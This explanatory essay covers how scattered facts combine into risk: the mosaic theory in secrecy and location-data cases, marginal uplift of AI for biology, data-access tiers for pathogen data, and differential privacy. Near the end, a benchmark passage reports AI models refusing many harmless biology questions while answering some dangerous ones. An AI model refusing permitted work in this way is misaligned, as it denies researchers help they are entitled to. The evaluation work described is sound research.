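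In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, described a bureau test named "Operation Mosaic," according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. Webster was concerned that people could combine records released at different times, or add what they already knew, and so expose informants or investigations. Ryan Shapiro later asked for the FBI's records of the test. In 2019 the court ruled that the FBI hadn't adequately explained why three files containing the words "Operation Mosaic" had nothing to do with his request. The dispute was about the search for records, not about whether Webster's theory was sound, but it shows that judges can insist on specific reasons from a security agency.

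Testing one fact at a time could still miss a danger. Suppose a source is one of 16,000 people, and each record the agency releases gives half a bit of information about who it is. A single record raises the probability for the right person from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 11,300, which no judge would consider dangerous. But 28 such records, if independent, raise it to about one half. A court could judge a series of related requests together, provided the agency explains which records belong to the series and why. Without that condition, the agency could again claim that any fact might combine with any other.

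### Location records

People have also used the mosaic theory against the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court took the theory from secrecy cases and applied it to police surveillance, as emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* recounts. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and courts had previously judged each step of an investigation separately. Under the mosaic theory, many observations can together amount to a search even if no single one does. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain records of a phone's location over a long period. That case involved at least seven days of records, so lawyers disagreed about shorter periods.

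On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the Fourth Amendment covers even a short period of location records. Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery had obtained a "geofence warrant," which told Google to find the phones that had been near the bank. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters for about an hour, according to Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy by demanding such records "even though for only a limited time," as quoted in Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026).

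So the Court no longer needs to decide how many location records make a mosaic. This seems sensible, because the length of a record is a poor guide to how much the police can learn from it. They may learn more from an hour at a clinic or a political meeting than from a month of trips to work. An hour near a bank at the right time is also a very strong clue. If it narrows, say, ten million accounts to 20, it provides about 19 bits of information.

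The ruling doesn't forbid such searches, but it requires police to get a warrant, which they already had in Chatrie's case. Fritze (2026) reports in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* that the justices left the lower courts to decide whether that search met the Fourth Amendment's requirements, which include a warrant specific enough to keep police from simply fishing for suspects.

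## Measuring how much information adds to a risk

A judge who doubts a claim of secrecy can ask what the disputed fact would add to what an adversary already has. AI companies ask a similar question about a new model. They call the answer marginal uplift, meaning how much something raises a person's chance of achieving an outcome, compared with their chance without it. This test applies the argument that most links are negligible. Almost any fact might bear on how to make a weapon, but by this test a fact matters only if it makes someone noticeably more likely to succeed.

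### Who gains, and compared with what

Marginal uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

P(success | baseline and item) − P(success | baseline)

Here "success" means that a particular person or group achieves a particular goal, and the baseline is what they could do with the other information and tools available to them. So an item's uplift, like its relevance, isn't fixed. A guide to picking locks greatly helps a beginner who has no other source, but adds almost nothing for a locksmith, a beginner who already owns a similar guide, or a burglar who plans to break a window.

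Ratios and differences can give opposite impressions of how much help adds to a risk. Suppose AI help raises a novice's chance of success at a very hard task from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and an expert team's from 10% to 12%. The novice is now five times as likely to succeed and the team only 1.2 times, but the team's chance has risen by 500 times as many percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about governments and groups with similar resources, and recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. There may be far more than 500 novices for every expert team, though, in which case the help could add more successes among novices in total.

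A realistic baseline is what people would manage to find and understand in the time they have, which is much less than everything in print. Early skeptics argued that chatbots couldn't tell anyone anything that a search engine couldn't find. But Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, sees a stark difference between getting a complete answer to a typed question and trying to find the pieces yourself and probably failing, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The clues that identified anonymous accounts were also public, yet hardly anyone had put them together.

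Uplift also leaves out how many people try. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a success would do. An item of information that only makes a project look easier could increase the number of attempts without improving anyone's chances.

### The baselines companies use

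This way of thinking became prominent in a dispute about open models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and modify. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They thought the dispute was so heated partly because each earlier study covered only some of the steps in a full analysis. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps, which begin with specifying the threat and examining the existing risk and defenses before estimating what the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, though they expected the risk to change as models improved.

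The leading companies now write similar comparisons into their safety rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021." The company was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model.

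Anterola and colleagues compare this rule with those of two other companies. Google DeepMind asks whether the uplift to people with low to medium resources would cause additional harm "at severe scale." Anthropic asks whether a model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed this test. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to address the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The word "materially" means that these laws also depend on how much a model adds.

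In November 2026, Reflection AI used a different baseline for Beam, its first open model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited," meaning that it doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. Unlike OpenAI's baseline, which is fixed at 2021, this one can rise whenever someone releases another open model.

### Novices in the laboratory

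The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people AI help, give a similar group the same resources without AI, and compare how they do. The largest such trial in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters turned off.

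Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

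The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined the tasks in a single model and estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

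AI help made a much larger difference on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single task under one of these conditions. AI help raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. Zhang and colleagues report this as a factor of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), which seems to be an odds ratio. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

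The participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. A more basic problem is that someone who only copies a model's answer counts as having received uplift. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many participants would have scored higher if they had copied more. Laboratory work with cells can't be done by copying an answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer work and laboratories, and these two trials illustrate why.

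Reflection AI's own trial shows how much a result depends on the comparison group. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model, so there was no group without AI. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most participants in both groups scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

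Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The many zeros suggest that neither helped a typical participant much. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure what either model added. The person who scored 56 is also the sort of case that matters for a rare and serious crime. The trial also doesn't show that Beam is safer. If one user in ten could reach a score like that with either model, a group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time.

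### What a null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues' main result showed no statistically significant difference between people with and without AI, but it was compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

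No practical trial could reliably detect a much smaller effect. Suppose an item multiplies the odds of success by 1.1, which would raise the probability of success from 6.6% to 7.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 27,000 people in each group, roughly 350 times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. If a practical trial finds no effect, that is therefore hardly any evidence against an effect of this size.

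The trial can still be good evidence against a large effect. Biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), which tests AI models, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which researchers had previously argued about.

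The result applies to the models of mid-2025, and the companies released four new ones during the trial. Whether it holds for later models depends on why the AI group did no better. Joe Torres, another co-author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations and also found frequent wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, more accurate models could help novices considerably more.

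Better test scores alone wouldn't prove this, because in 2025 models that already outscored most experts on virology questions gave no clear benefit in the laboratory. The participants may have used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The METR article recommends repeating such trials about every six months.

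### Twenty small gains

Suppose someone has a 1% chance of succeeding at a harmful project, and a new piece of information multiplies the odds by 1.1. The chance rises to 1.1%, an increase hardly anyone would think worth preventing. But after twenty such pieces, the odds are 6.7 times what they were, and the chance is 6.4%. This assumes that the pieces don't repeat one another, so each helps just as much when someone already has the others.

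Adding up the separate effects would also give too low a total. Each item adds a tenth of a percentage point when tested alone, so the sum for twenty items is two points. Together they add 5.4 points, because each one multiplies odds that the others have already raised.

Now suppose the items are successive releases of a model, and the developer compares each with the one before.

| Release | Chance of success | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
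|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 5th | 1.60% | 0.14 points | 0.60 points |
| 10th | 2.55% | 0.23 points | 1.55 points |
| 15th | 4.05% | 0.35 points | 3.05 points |
| 20th | 6.36% | 0.54 points | 5.36 points |

If the developer withholds a release only when it raises the risk by more than one percentage point over the previous release, it will publish all twenty. If it applies the same limit to the total increase since the start, it will withhold the eighth. The developer could also give one group all the items at once and another group none. For a task that 6.6% of people complete without help, twenty such items would raise the figure to 32%, and a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would almost certainly detect that increase.

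Something similar may have happened with real models. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on a written protocol by 1.82, and its successor, Opus 4.5, multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Measured against Opus 4, Opus 4.5 added only about 8%. The trials were small, no uncertainty intervals were published, and the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, so the figures illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of a trend.

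Comparisons between companies can hide the total in the same way. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models. That was only 0.3 points above the next best, but 30 points above a reference score for human experts. Reflection AI correctly judged that Beam's abilities fell within the existing field. But if every developer reasons this way, the field can keep improving without any one developer making a material difference.

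Reflection AI still has a point, because withholding Beam wouldn't have taken Kimi K3 away from anyone. A company deciding about one model has good reason to ask what that model changes, and comparing it with the latest rival is a good way to find out. But that comparison can't show whether the combined effect of all the models has become too large. Measuring that requires a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021.

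A fixed baseline also has problems. Researchers can block chatbots in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't restore the internet of 2021 or the habits of people who used it. If they compare against old results instead, they may credit AI with gains that came from cheaper equipment or better textbooks. And once one model exceeds the threshold, every later model of similar ability will too, even one that adds no further risk. Reporting both figures would be most informative, since the fixed one measures how much the danger has grown and the other measures how much of that growth a particular decision could prevent.

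### Bottlenecks

The usual reply to the twenty-item example is that real projects have bottlenecks. Someone may need the right information, the skill to carry out the work, and the materials. If any of these is missing, the project fails, so the chance of success is the product of the three separate chances. Suppose they are 50% for information, 10% for skill and 20% for materials, which gives the same 1% as before. If all twenty items help only with information, they raise the chance of having it from 50% to 87%, but the chance of success rises only from 1% to 1.7%. Even perfect information couldn't raise it above 2%.

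In biology, practical skill seems to be a real bottleneck. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* points out that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades. Biologists learn to follow them through years of practice beside someone more experienced, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid correctly. This may explain why the same kind of AI help made a large difference on written questions but little difference in the laboratory.

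The strength of the reply depends on what the small gains improve. If the twenty items are spread about evenly over information, skill and materials, the chance of success rises to 3.6%. For someone who already has the skill and the materials, and whose 1% chance reflects only missing information, it rises to 6.4%. So bottlenecks offer the least protection against trained people, whom the trials with novices didn't study. There may also be several ways past an obstacle. With two independent routes that each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such an obstacle as if there were only one way past it makes the risk look smaller than it is.

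Information can also make up for some of what looks like a lack of skill. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. In the DNA task, by contrast, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so at least part of what participants lacked was correct information.

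Bottlenecks can also ease over time. Anterola and colleagues cite AI systems that watch laboratory work through smart glasses and guide it as it happens, and robots that do some of the work. None of this shows that a novice could make a weapon from start to finish, but it means that barriers of skill or equipment need measuring again as the tools improve. Anterola and colleagues found no standard test for some of the later stages.

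Forecasters seem to expect bottlenecks to limit how much any future gain in novices' laboratory success would raise the risk of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Some of the gap between five and two may reflect outbreaks that have nothing to do with novices, such as laboratory accidents. A doubling would still be a large increase in the risk of an event that could kill a great many people.

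## Setting limits on information by topic or by expected harm

Suppose a museum plans to move a valuable painting on one of the next 64 nights and wants to keep the date from thieves. It forbids its staff to publish anything about the move. But the city posts a street-closure permit that narrows the date to 16 nights. The guards' overtime roster rules out half of those, and a notice about early deliveries to the museum café rules out half of the rest. A thief who finds all three documents has only four nights to watch. The museum's rule didn't cover them because they were classed as traffic, payroll and catering information.

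If any fact can bear on any question, the museum would have to suppress every fact if it instead tried to suppress everything that bears on the date of the move. Even the weather forecast and the school holidays are relevant, because movers avoid heavy rain and prefer quiet streets.

The middle position is that relevance comes in degrees, so a limit needs a threshold. Suppose the painting is worth $1 million and the thieves will get it if they pick the right night. Knowing about the permit raises their chance from 1 in 64 to 1 in 16, which adds about $47,000 to the museum's expected loss. Knowing the school holidays might raise it only to 1 in 63, adding about $250. The museum has good reason to ask the city to delay posting the permit, but not to ask it to keep the school holidays secret.

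The museum's original rule was a topic-based limit, which restricts information by its subject. Comparing the permit with the holidays leads to a risk-based limit, which restricts information by how much it is likely to add to a particular harm. A risk-based limit is clearly better for the museum, but it is easy to apply only because the example gives exact probabilities.

### The basement and the number 333

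In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers a stricter limit, under which an AI would not model some part of reality, or model it only crudely. One purpose would be to keep an AI from understanding its programmers well enough to manipulate them. He asks how anyone could build an AI that was very good at predicting everything else in the world but neither knew nor wanted to know what was in your basement.

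Limits by topic are hard to set because most facts are linked to many others. Suppose you have a freezer in your basement. An AI that tries to predict your electricity bill, your grocery shopping and the hum in your kitchen as accurately as possible might come to assume a steady 100-watt load under the floor that keeps meat from spoiling. This assumption would do the same job as a model of the basement, even though it wouldn't officially be one. Yudkowsky expects many naive solutions to fail in this way.

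His other example is a very good mathematician who never knows whether 333 is a prime number. To stay ignorant, the mathematician would have to be unable to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. They also could not use "casting out nines", an old way of checking arithmetic by adding up digits, because the digits of 333 add up to nine, which means nine divides it. Removing the statement "333 is not prime" from every textbook would not stop the mathematician from working it out.

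Yudkowsky then concedes that people who want an exclusion for a practical reason may not need a perfect one. They might accept somewhat worse predictions about everything else, or a little leftover knowledge of the excluded subject. This concession is the more useful part of his page for anyone writing rules. An AI can do without knowing about the freezer if it is allowed to be slightly wrong about your electricity bill. The filtering experiments suggest that the loss can be small, since models trained without viral proteins did almost as well on other proteins. This approach is much less promising for something like 333, which anyone who can do arithmetic can work out. Someone still has to decide how much leftover knowledge is acceptable.

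### Five levels for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed proposal for making that decision. It defines five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for biological data that could train AI models. Data is sorted by how much each kind is expected to contribute to specific abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily.

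| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who would get access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
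| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with an approved purpose |
| BDL-4 | How variants of likely pandemic viruses become worse than the known forms | Users who pass screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. The rules would apply only to new data because nobody can recall data from the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out. At the top two levels, researchers would use a "trusted research environment", a secure system where they run their own programs and can take out only checked results. Researchers in England already analyze health data this way.

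There is some evidence that the restricted data matter. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and both models did poorly on tests involving the missing viruses. Some of the BDL researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses. So leaving data out of a model does not protect people for long if anyone can download the data and train the model on them.

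Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume data mainly give a model abilities closely related to what the data contain. They expect measurements of what a virus does to matter more than its genetic sequence alone, because cells and bodies are so complex and noisy that the sequence is a poor guide. But they point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If models can generalize well enough from large amounts of such limited data, they write, the framework "would require revision".

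The dispute about weak links affects how much danger the proposed restrictions would remove. If distant data add little, restricting a small set of data removes most of the danger. But if a capable model can combine distant data to make up for what is missing, much of the danger remains in the unrestricted BDL-0 data. Aaron Maiwald, one of the proposal's authors, also led the experiments on removing viral proteins from training data. The results mostly support narrow restrictions, but the non-viral relatives of viral proteins, which mattered more in larger models, would presumably count as BDL-0 and stay unrestricted.

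Adding those relatives to the restricted list, and then their relatives, would lead back to banning everything. Limiting access to the finished models might work better. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four risk levels by what someone could misuse them to do, and count a model's ability to work for many kinds of organisms as an extra risk. They would allow fully open release only at the lowest level. For the other levels, they recommend making developer-hosted versions easier to access than downloadable ones, because a host can watch for suspicious requests.

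This approach covers a dangerous ability no matter which data produced it, but someone has to detect the ability first. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no established best practices for assigning the levels. In one of their examples, they put a broad model trained on sequences from many forms of life at the second-lowest level if nobody has checked its predictions by experiment. If weak links add up, this kind of model is the most likely to have abilities that nobody expected.

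### Delays and the COVID-19 case

Vaccine developers need much of the data that others might misuse. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the BDLs would have worked at the start of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10. Within weeks, others were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research data might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

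Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the Covid-19 outbreak would be. Vaccine designers would have had to wait for a decision from an expert panel that might not yet have met.

This is a good objection to the exemption, but perhaps not to the levels themselves. Governments could reverse the default, so that data on a newly discovered human virus stayed open unless a panel voted to restrict them. That would have avoided the delay in 2020. But it would also leave data open on a virus to which nobody is immune, and a later vote couldn't undo their release. The post's author also recognizes that open data are most valuable when the case for restricting them is strongest.

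Controls can also slow research when there is no emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues report that US committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request, and that researchers find some decisions arbitrary and have almost no way to appeal. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines, a neutral appeals body and an independent board to write the rules. Carter and Butchello warn that checks on whether a user is legitimate tend to favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. International sharing is already fragile, and according to RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026), rivalry between states now determines who shares genetic sequences with whom.

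Good biological data sets are also scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to a National Academies study reported in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). This scarcity makes restricting a data set a bigger loss to science, but also more effective, because someone who can't get the data will have trouble producing a substitute.

### A budget for small leaks

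The museum's job would be easier if it could add up everything its notices, rosters and permits revealed. Computer scientists have worked out how to do this for one kind of secret, a person's record in a database.

Suppose a hospital answers only questions about large groups. Someone asks how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named Smith carry it. If only one patient is named Smith, the difference between the two answers reveals whether that patient carries the trait. The hospital could try to spot such combinations and refuse to answer. But Dwork and Roth explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) that a refusal can itself reveal information, and that if people can ask complicated enough questions, there may be no procedure for recognizing every dangerous pair.

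Differential privacy adds randomness to the answers instead. An older survey method shows the idea. Each person asked whether they have broken the law flips a coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Lawbreakers say yes three-quarters of the time and everyone else a quarter of the time, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of only 3, or 1.6 bits. Yet if 30% of 10,000 people say yes, the researcher can estimate that about 10% have broken the law, because doubling 30% and subtracting 50 points removes the effect of the coins.

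In general, a method of answering has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases A and B that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

P(answer in S | A) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S | B).

This limits the weight of evidence that an answer can provide about one person's record. The limit is in nats, so an answer with a privacy loss of 0.01 provides at most 0.014 bits, a quarter of the weight of the 51/49 clue.

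The cap holds no matter what else the reader knows or how intelligent they are. Dwork and Roth write that nobody can increase the loss by "sitting in a corner and thinking about the output". So for this kind of secret, it doesn't matter how good the reader is at combining weak links.

The losses from many answers can also be added up. If a database gives 10,000 answers with a loss of 0.01 each, simple addition limits the total to 100. That is no protection, since it allows the odds to change by a factor of about 10⁴³. But the total could get that high only if every answer pointed the same way. Because the noise is random, some answers point toward the truth and some away from it, and they largely cancel, as the appearances and absences of the 51/49 clue did. A result called advanced composition uses this to give a much lower limit,

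ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

where k is the number of answers and δ is the probability that the total exceeds the limit. With 10,000 answers, a loss of 0.01 each and a δ of one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.01. The total is about 6.3, or nine bits. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, improved on the earlier limits, so even 6.3 is higher than necessary.

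Nine bits could still be too much, since they could raise a probability from 1 in 1,000 to about one third. Whoever runs the database can lower the total by answering fewer questions or adding more noise. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares allocating the privacy budget to dividing a sum of money, because a larger share makes one part of a system more accurate and leaves less for the rest.

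Databases can limit a person's total privacy loss without coordinating. Dwork and Roth imagine that Bob's records are in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. If each database keeps its privacy loss to about 1/800, his total will almost certainly stay near 1 or below. If the losses were simply added together, each database would have to keep its loss to 1/10,000 to guarantee a total of at most 1. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully, although a lack of standards makes it harder to judge what software sellers promise.

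### Why dangerous capability has no such budget

Differential privacy protects individual records but deliberately lets people learn general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums whether or not he took part. Dwork and Roth don't count this as a loss of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. They also explain that nobody can promise readers will learn nothing new about a person, because readers learn something general from any useful database and can combine it with what they already know about him. Knowledge of how a virus spreads or how a lock fails is also general, so differential privacy isn't designed to hide it.

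A developer could use differential privacy in training to limit any single document's influence on an AI model. But the limit gets weaker for groups of documents. If the privacy loss for one document is at most 0.1, the limit for 1,000 documents on the same subject is 100, which is no limit in practice. The model could still learn a subject that many documents cover. It would mostly lose facts that appear in only a few documents, and nearly all of those are harmless.

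A deeper problem is that facts don't come with noise. The noise in a differentially private answer caps how much it can reveal, whatever answers came before it, so the caps can be combined into a total. An ordinary fact has no such cap because, like either of the two private coin tosses, it can reveal nothing alone but settle a question when combined with another fact.

To give each fact a comparable cap, researchers would have to find the most it could improve anyone's odds of causing harm, given any combination of the other facts. With only twenty facts, that would mean testing each one against more than 500,000 combinations of the other nineteen. Uplift trials can hardly detect a small gain in even a single combination.

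The practice of counting related releases toward a single total does carry over from differential privacy. Bloomfield and colleagues want the amount of data to help determine how strictly a rule applies, and they suggest capping how much each user can obtain in a given period. Such caps are crude, because a thousand records of little use may matter less than one useful record, but a provider can enforce them.

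Defenders can also combine small clues about people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarizes an August 2026 report from the research organization RAND. Someone preparing an attack might question several AI models and buy from several suppliers, so each company would see only ambiguous activity. The companies could reveal the pattern by pooling their records, but they would need a shared system that none of them could provide alone. Pooling would combine many weak links to prevent harm, but it would also expose innocent researchers to a lot of surveillance.

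### What a risk-based rule has to specify

Without a formula for capability, a risk-based rule has to state what it is meant to limit. Six things seem necessary, and the museum offers an example of each.

| Part of the rule | What it settles | The museum's version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which outcome the rule should prevent | Theft of the painting during the move |
| Actor | Who might cause it | A gang with no one inside the museum |
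| Baseline | What the actor can already find out | Everything public now |
| Threshold | How much risk is too much | A chance above 1 in 16 of picking the right night |
| Accumulation rule | Which releases count together | Everything the museum or the city publishes that helps predict the date |
| Review date | When someone must check the rule again | Every two weeks until the move |

Under this rule, the city may post the permit, which brings the thieves exactly to 1 in 16, but the roster must then stay private. Without the accumulation clause, the museum could release the roster too, because the roster alone would leave the thieves with 32 nights. Even the school holidays matter more as other facts come out. They add $250 to the expected loss when the thieves know nothing else, but about $4,000 when they are already down to four nights.

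The review date matters even if nobody publishes anything. Once 48 nights have passed without a move, only 16 remain, so the thieves have reached the threshold just by waiting. Similarly, a data set that is harmless today may become dangerous when a better model can use it, and a restriction may become pointless once the same data are available elsewhere. Jassi Pannu, one of the BDL authors, told Axios that people have repeatedly been bad at predicting what AI will be able to do. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) therefore ask governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

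Existing rules usually contain only some of the six parts. One of Anthropic's thresholds, which Anterola and colleagues quote, is whether a model would "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. This specifies a harm and an actor, but "significantly" is vague and there is no baseline. OpenAI's rule does have a baseline, the tools of 2021. The BDL proposal is specific about dangerous abilities and calls for regular review, but the definitions of its levels don't specify whose abilities would increase, or by how much.

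It can be impossible to tell whether a restriction is worthwhile without considering who it is meant to stop. According to the summary of RAND's report, restricting information or materials might stop an individual with few resources, but a state might get around the same restriction and would have to be deterred in other ways. The restriction burdens researchers equally in both cases, but they gain protection from it only in the first.

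The numbers in such a rule will often be guesses, because nobody knows the probability of a biological attack to within a factor of two. Even so, a limit such as "no more than a doubling of a trained team's chance of success" is definite enough for critics to dispute, and claims based on the mosaic theory seldom are.

### Topic rules as cheap substitutes

Judging every item by all six parts would be slow and expensive. Suppose scientists produce 10,000 new data sets a year and an expert review costs $5,000. Reviewing them all would cost $50 million. A checklist that asks only about the virus family, the type of data and the amount might cost $50 per data set, or $500,000. If 200 doubtful cases then went to experts, that would add $1 million, bringing the total to $1.5 million, or 3% of the cost of reviewing everything.

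Topic rules are also predictable. A scientist can look up whether a virus is on a list before starting an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that US policy has instead asked scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which invites people to treat similar cases differently. Their own definitions of levels also use the phrase "reasonably anticipated". They know this isn't precise enough, and want the proposed board to turn the definitions into objective rules that name virus families, data types and quantities. The experts would use expected harm to draw up a list for everyone else to follow.

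It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a file contains data from a listed virus family than to check whether someone estimated the risk honestly. Carter and Butchello also point out that many developers have neither the expertise nor the money for a full risk assessment.

Topic rules can even protect secrets better than case-by-case decisions, because a case-by-case refusal can show an adversary which facts matter. If the museum publishes its overtime roster every week except one, the thieves can infer which week to watch, whereas they would learn nothing if it never published rosters. Refusing to answer a database query can reveal information in the same way.

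The disadvantage is that topics match danger only roughly. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 AI models on 398 questions that they think models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they think models should always answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first set but answered only 76.3% of the second. If those rates held for 10,000 biology questions of which ten were dangerous, it would refuse nine or ten of the dangerous questions and about 2,400 of the harmless ones.

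That probably overstates the effect on ordinary biologists, because the wrongly refused questions were mostly about subjects close to the dangerous ones. Better safeguards don't always lead to more wrongful refusals, either. Between May and July 2026, the share of the first set that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to the second set changed little.

Most of the 52 models also answered every question about one theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. That theme accounted for 42–45% of the questions that the four strictest models answered but should have refused. If the theme is as dangerous as the experts think, the developers made the same mistake as the museum did with the street permit. The benchmark can't show whether it is that dangerous, because it records whether a model gives the requested information, not how much the information would help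 anyone.

Regular tests of both permitted and restricted data sets could correct some of these errors. Each year, reviewers could test a random sample of permitted data sets to see whether any noticeably improves a model's dangerous abilities, and a sample of restricted ones to see which they could release. They should also test large groups of permitted data sets together, because a data set that adds only a little would pass when tested alone.

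Restricting information by topic wouldn't prevent every harm. The clues that identified anonymous forum users were about their jobs, cities and favorite films, and no government could sensibly restrict those subjects. It would make more sense to limit what AI tools will do with such scattered facts than to limit the facts themselves, though this wouldn't bind anyone who runs their own model.
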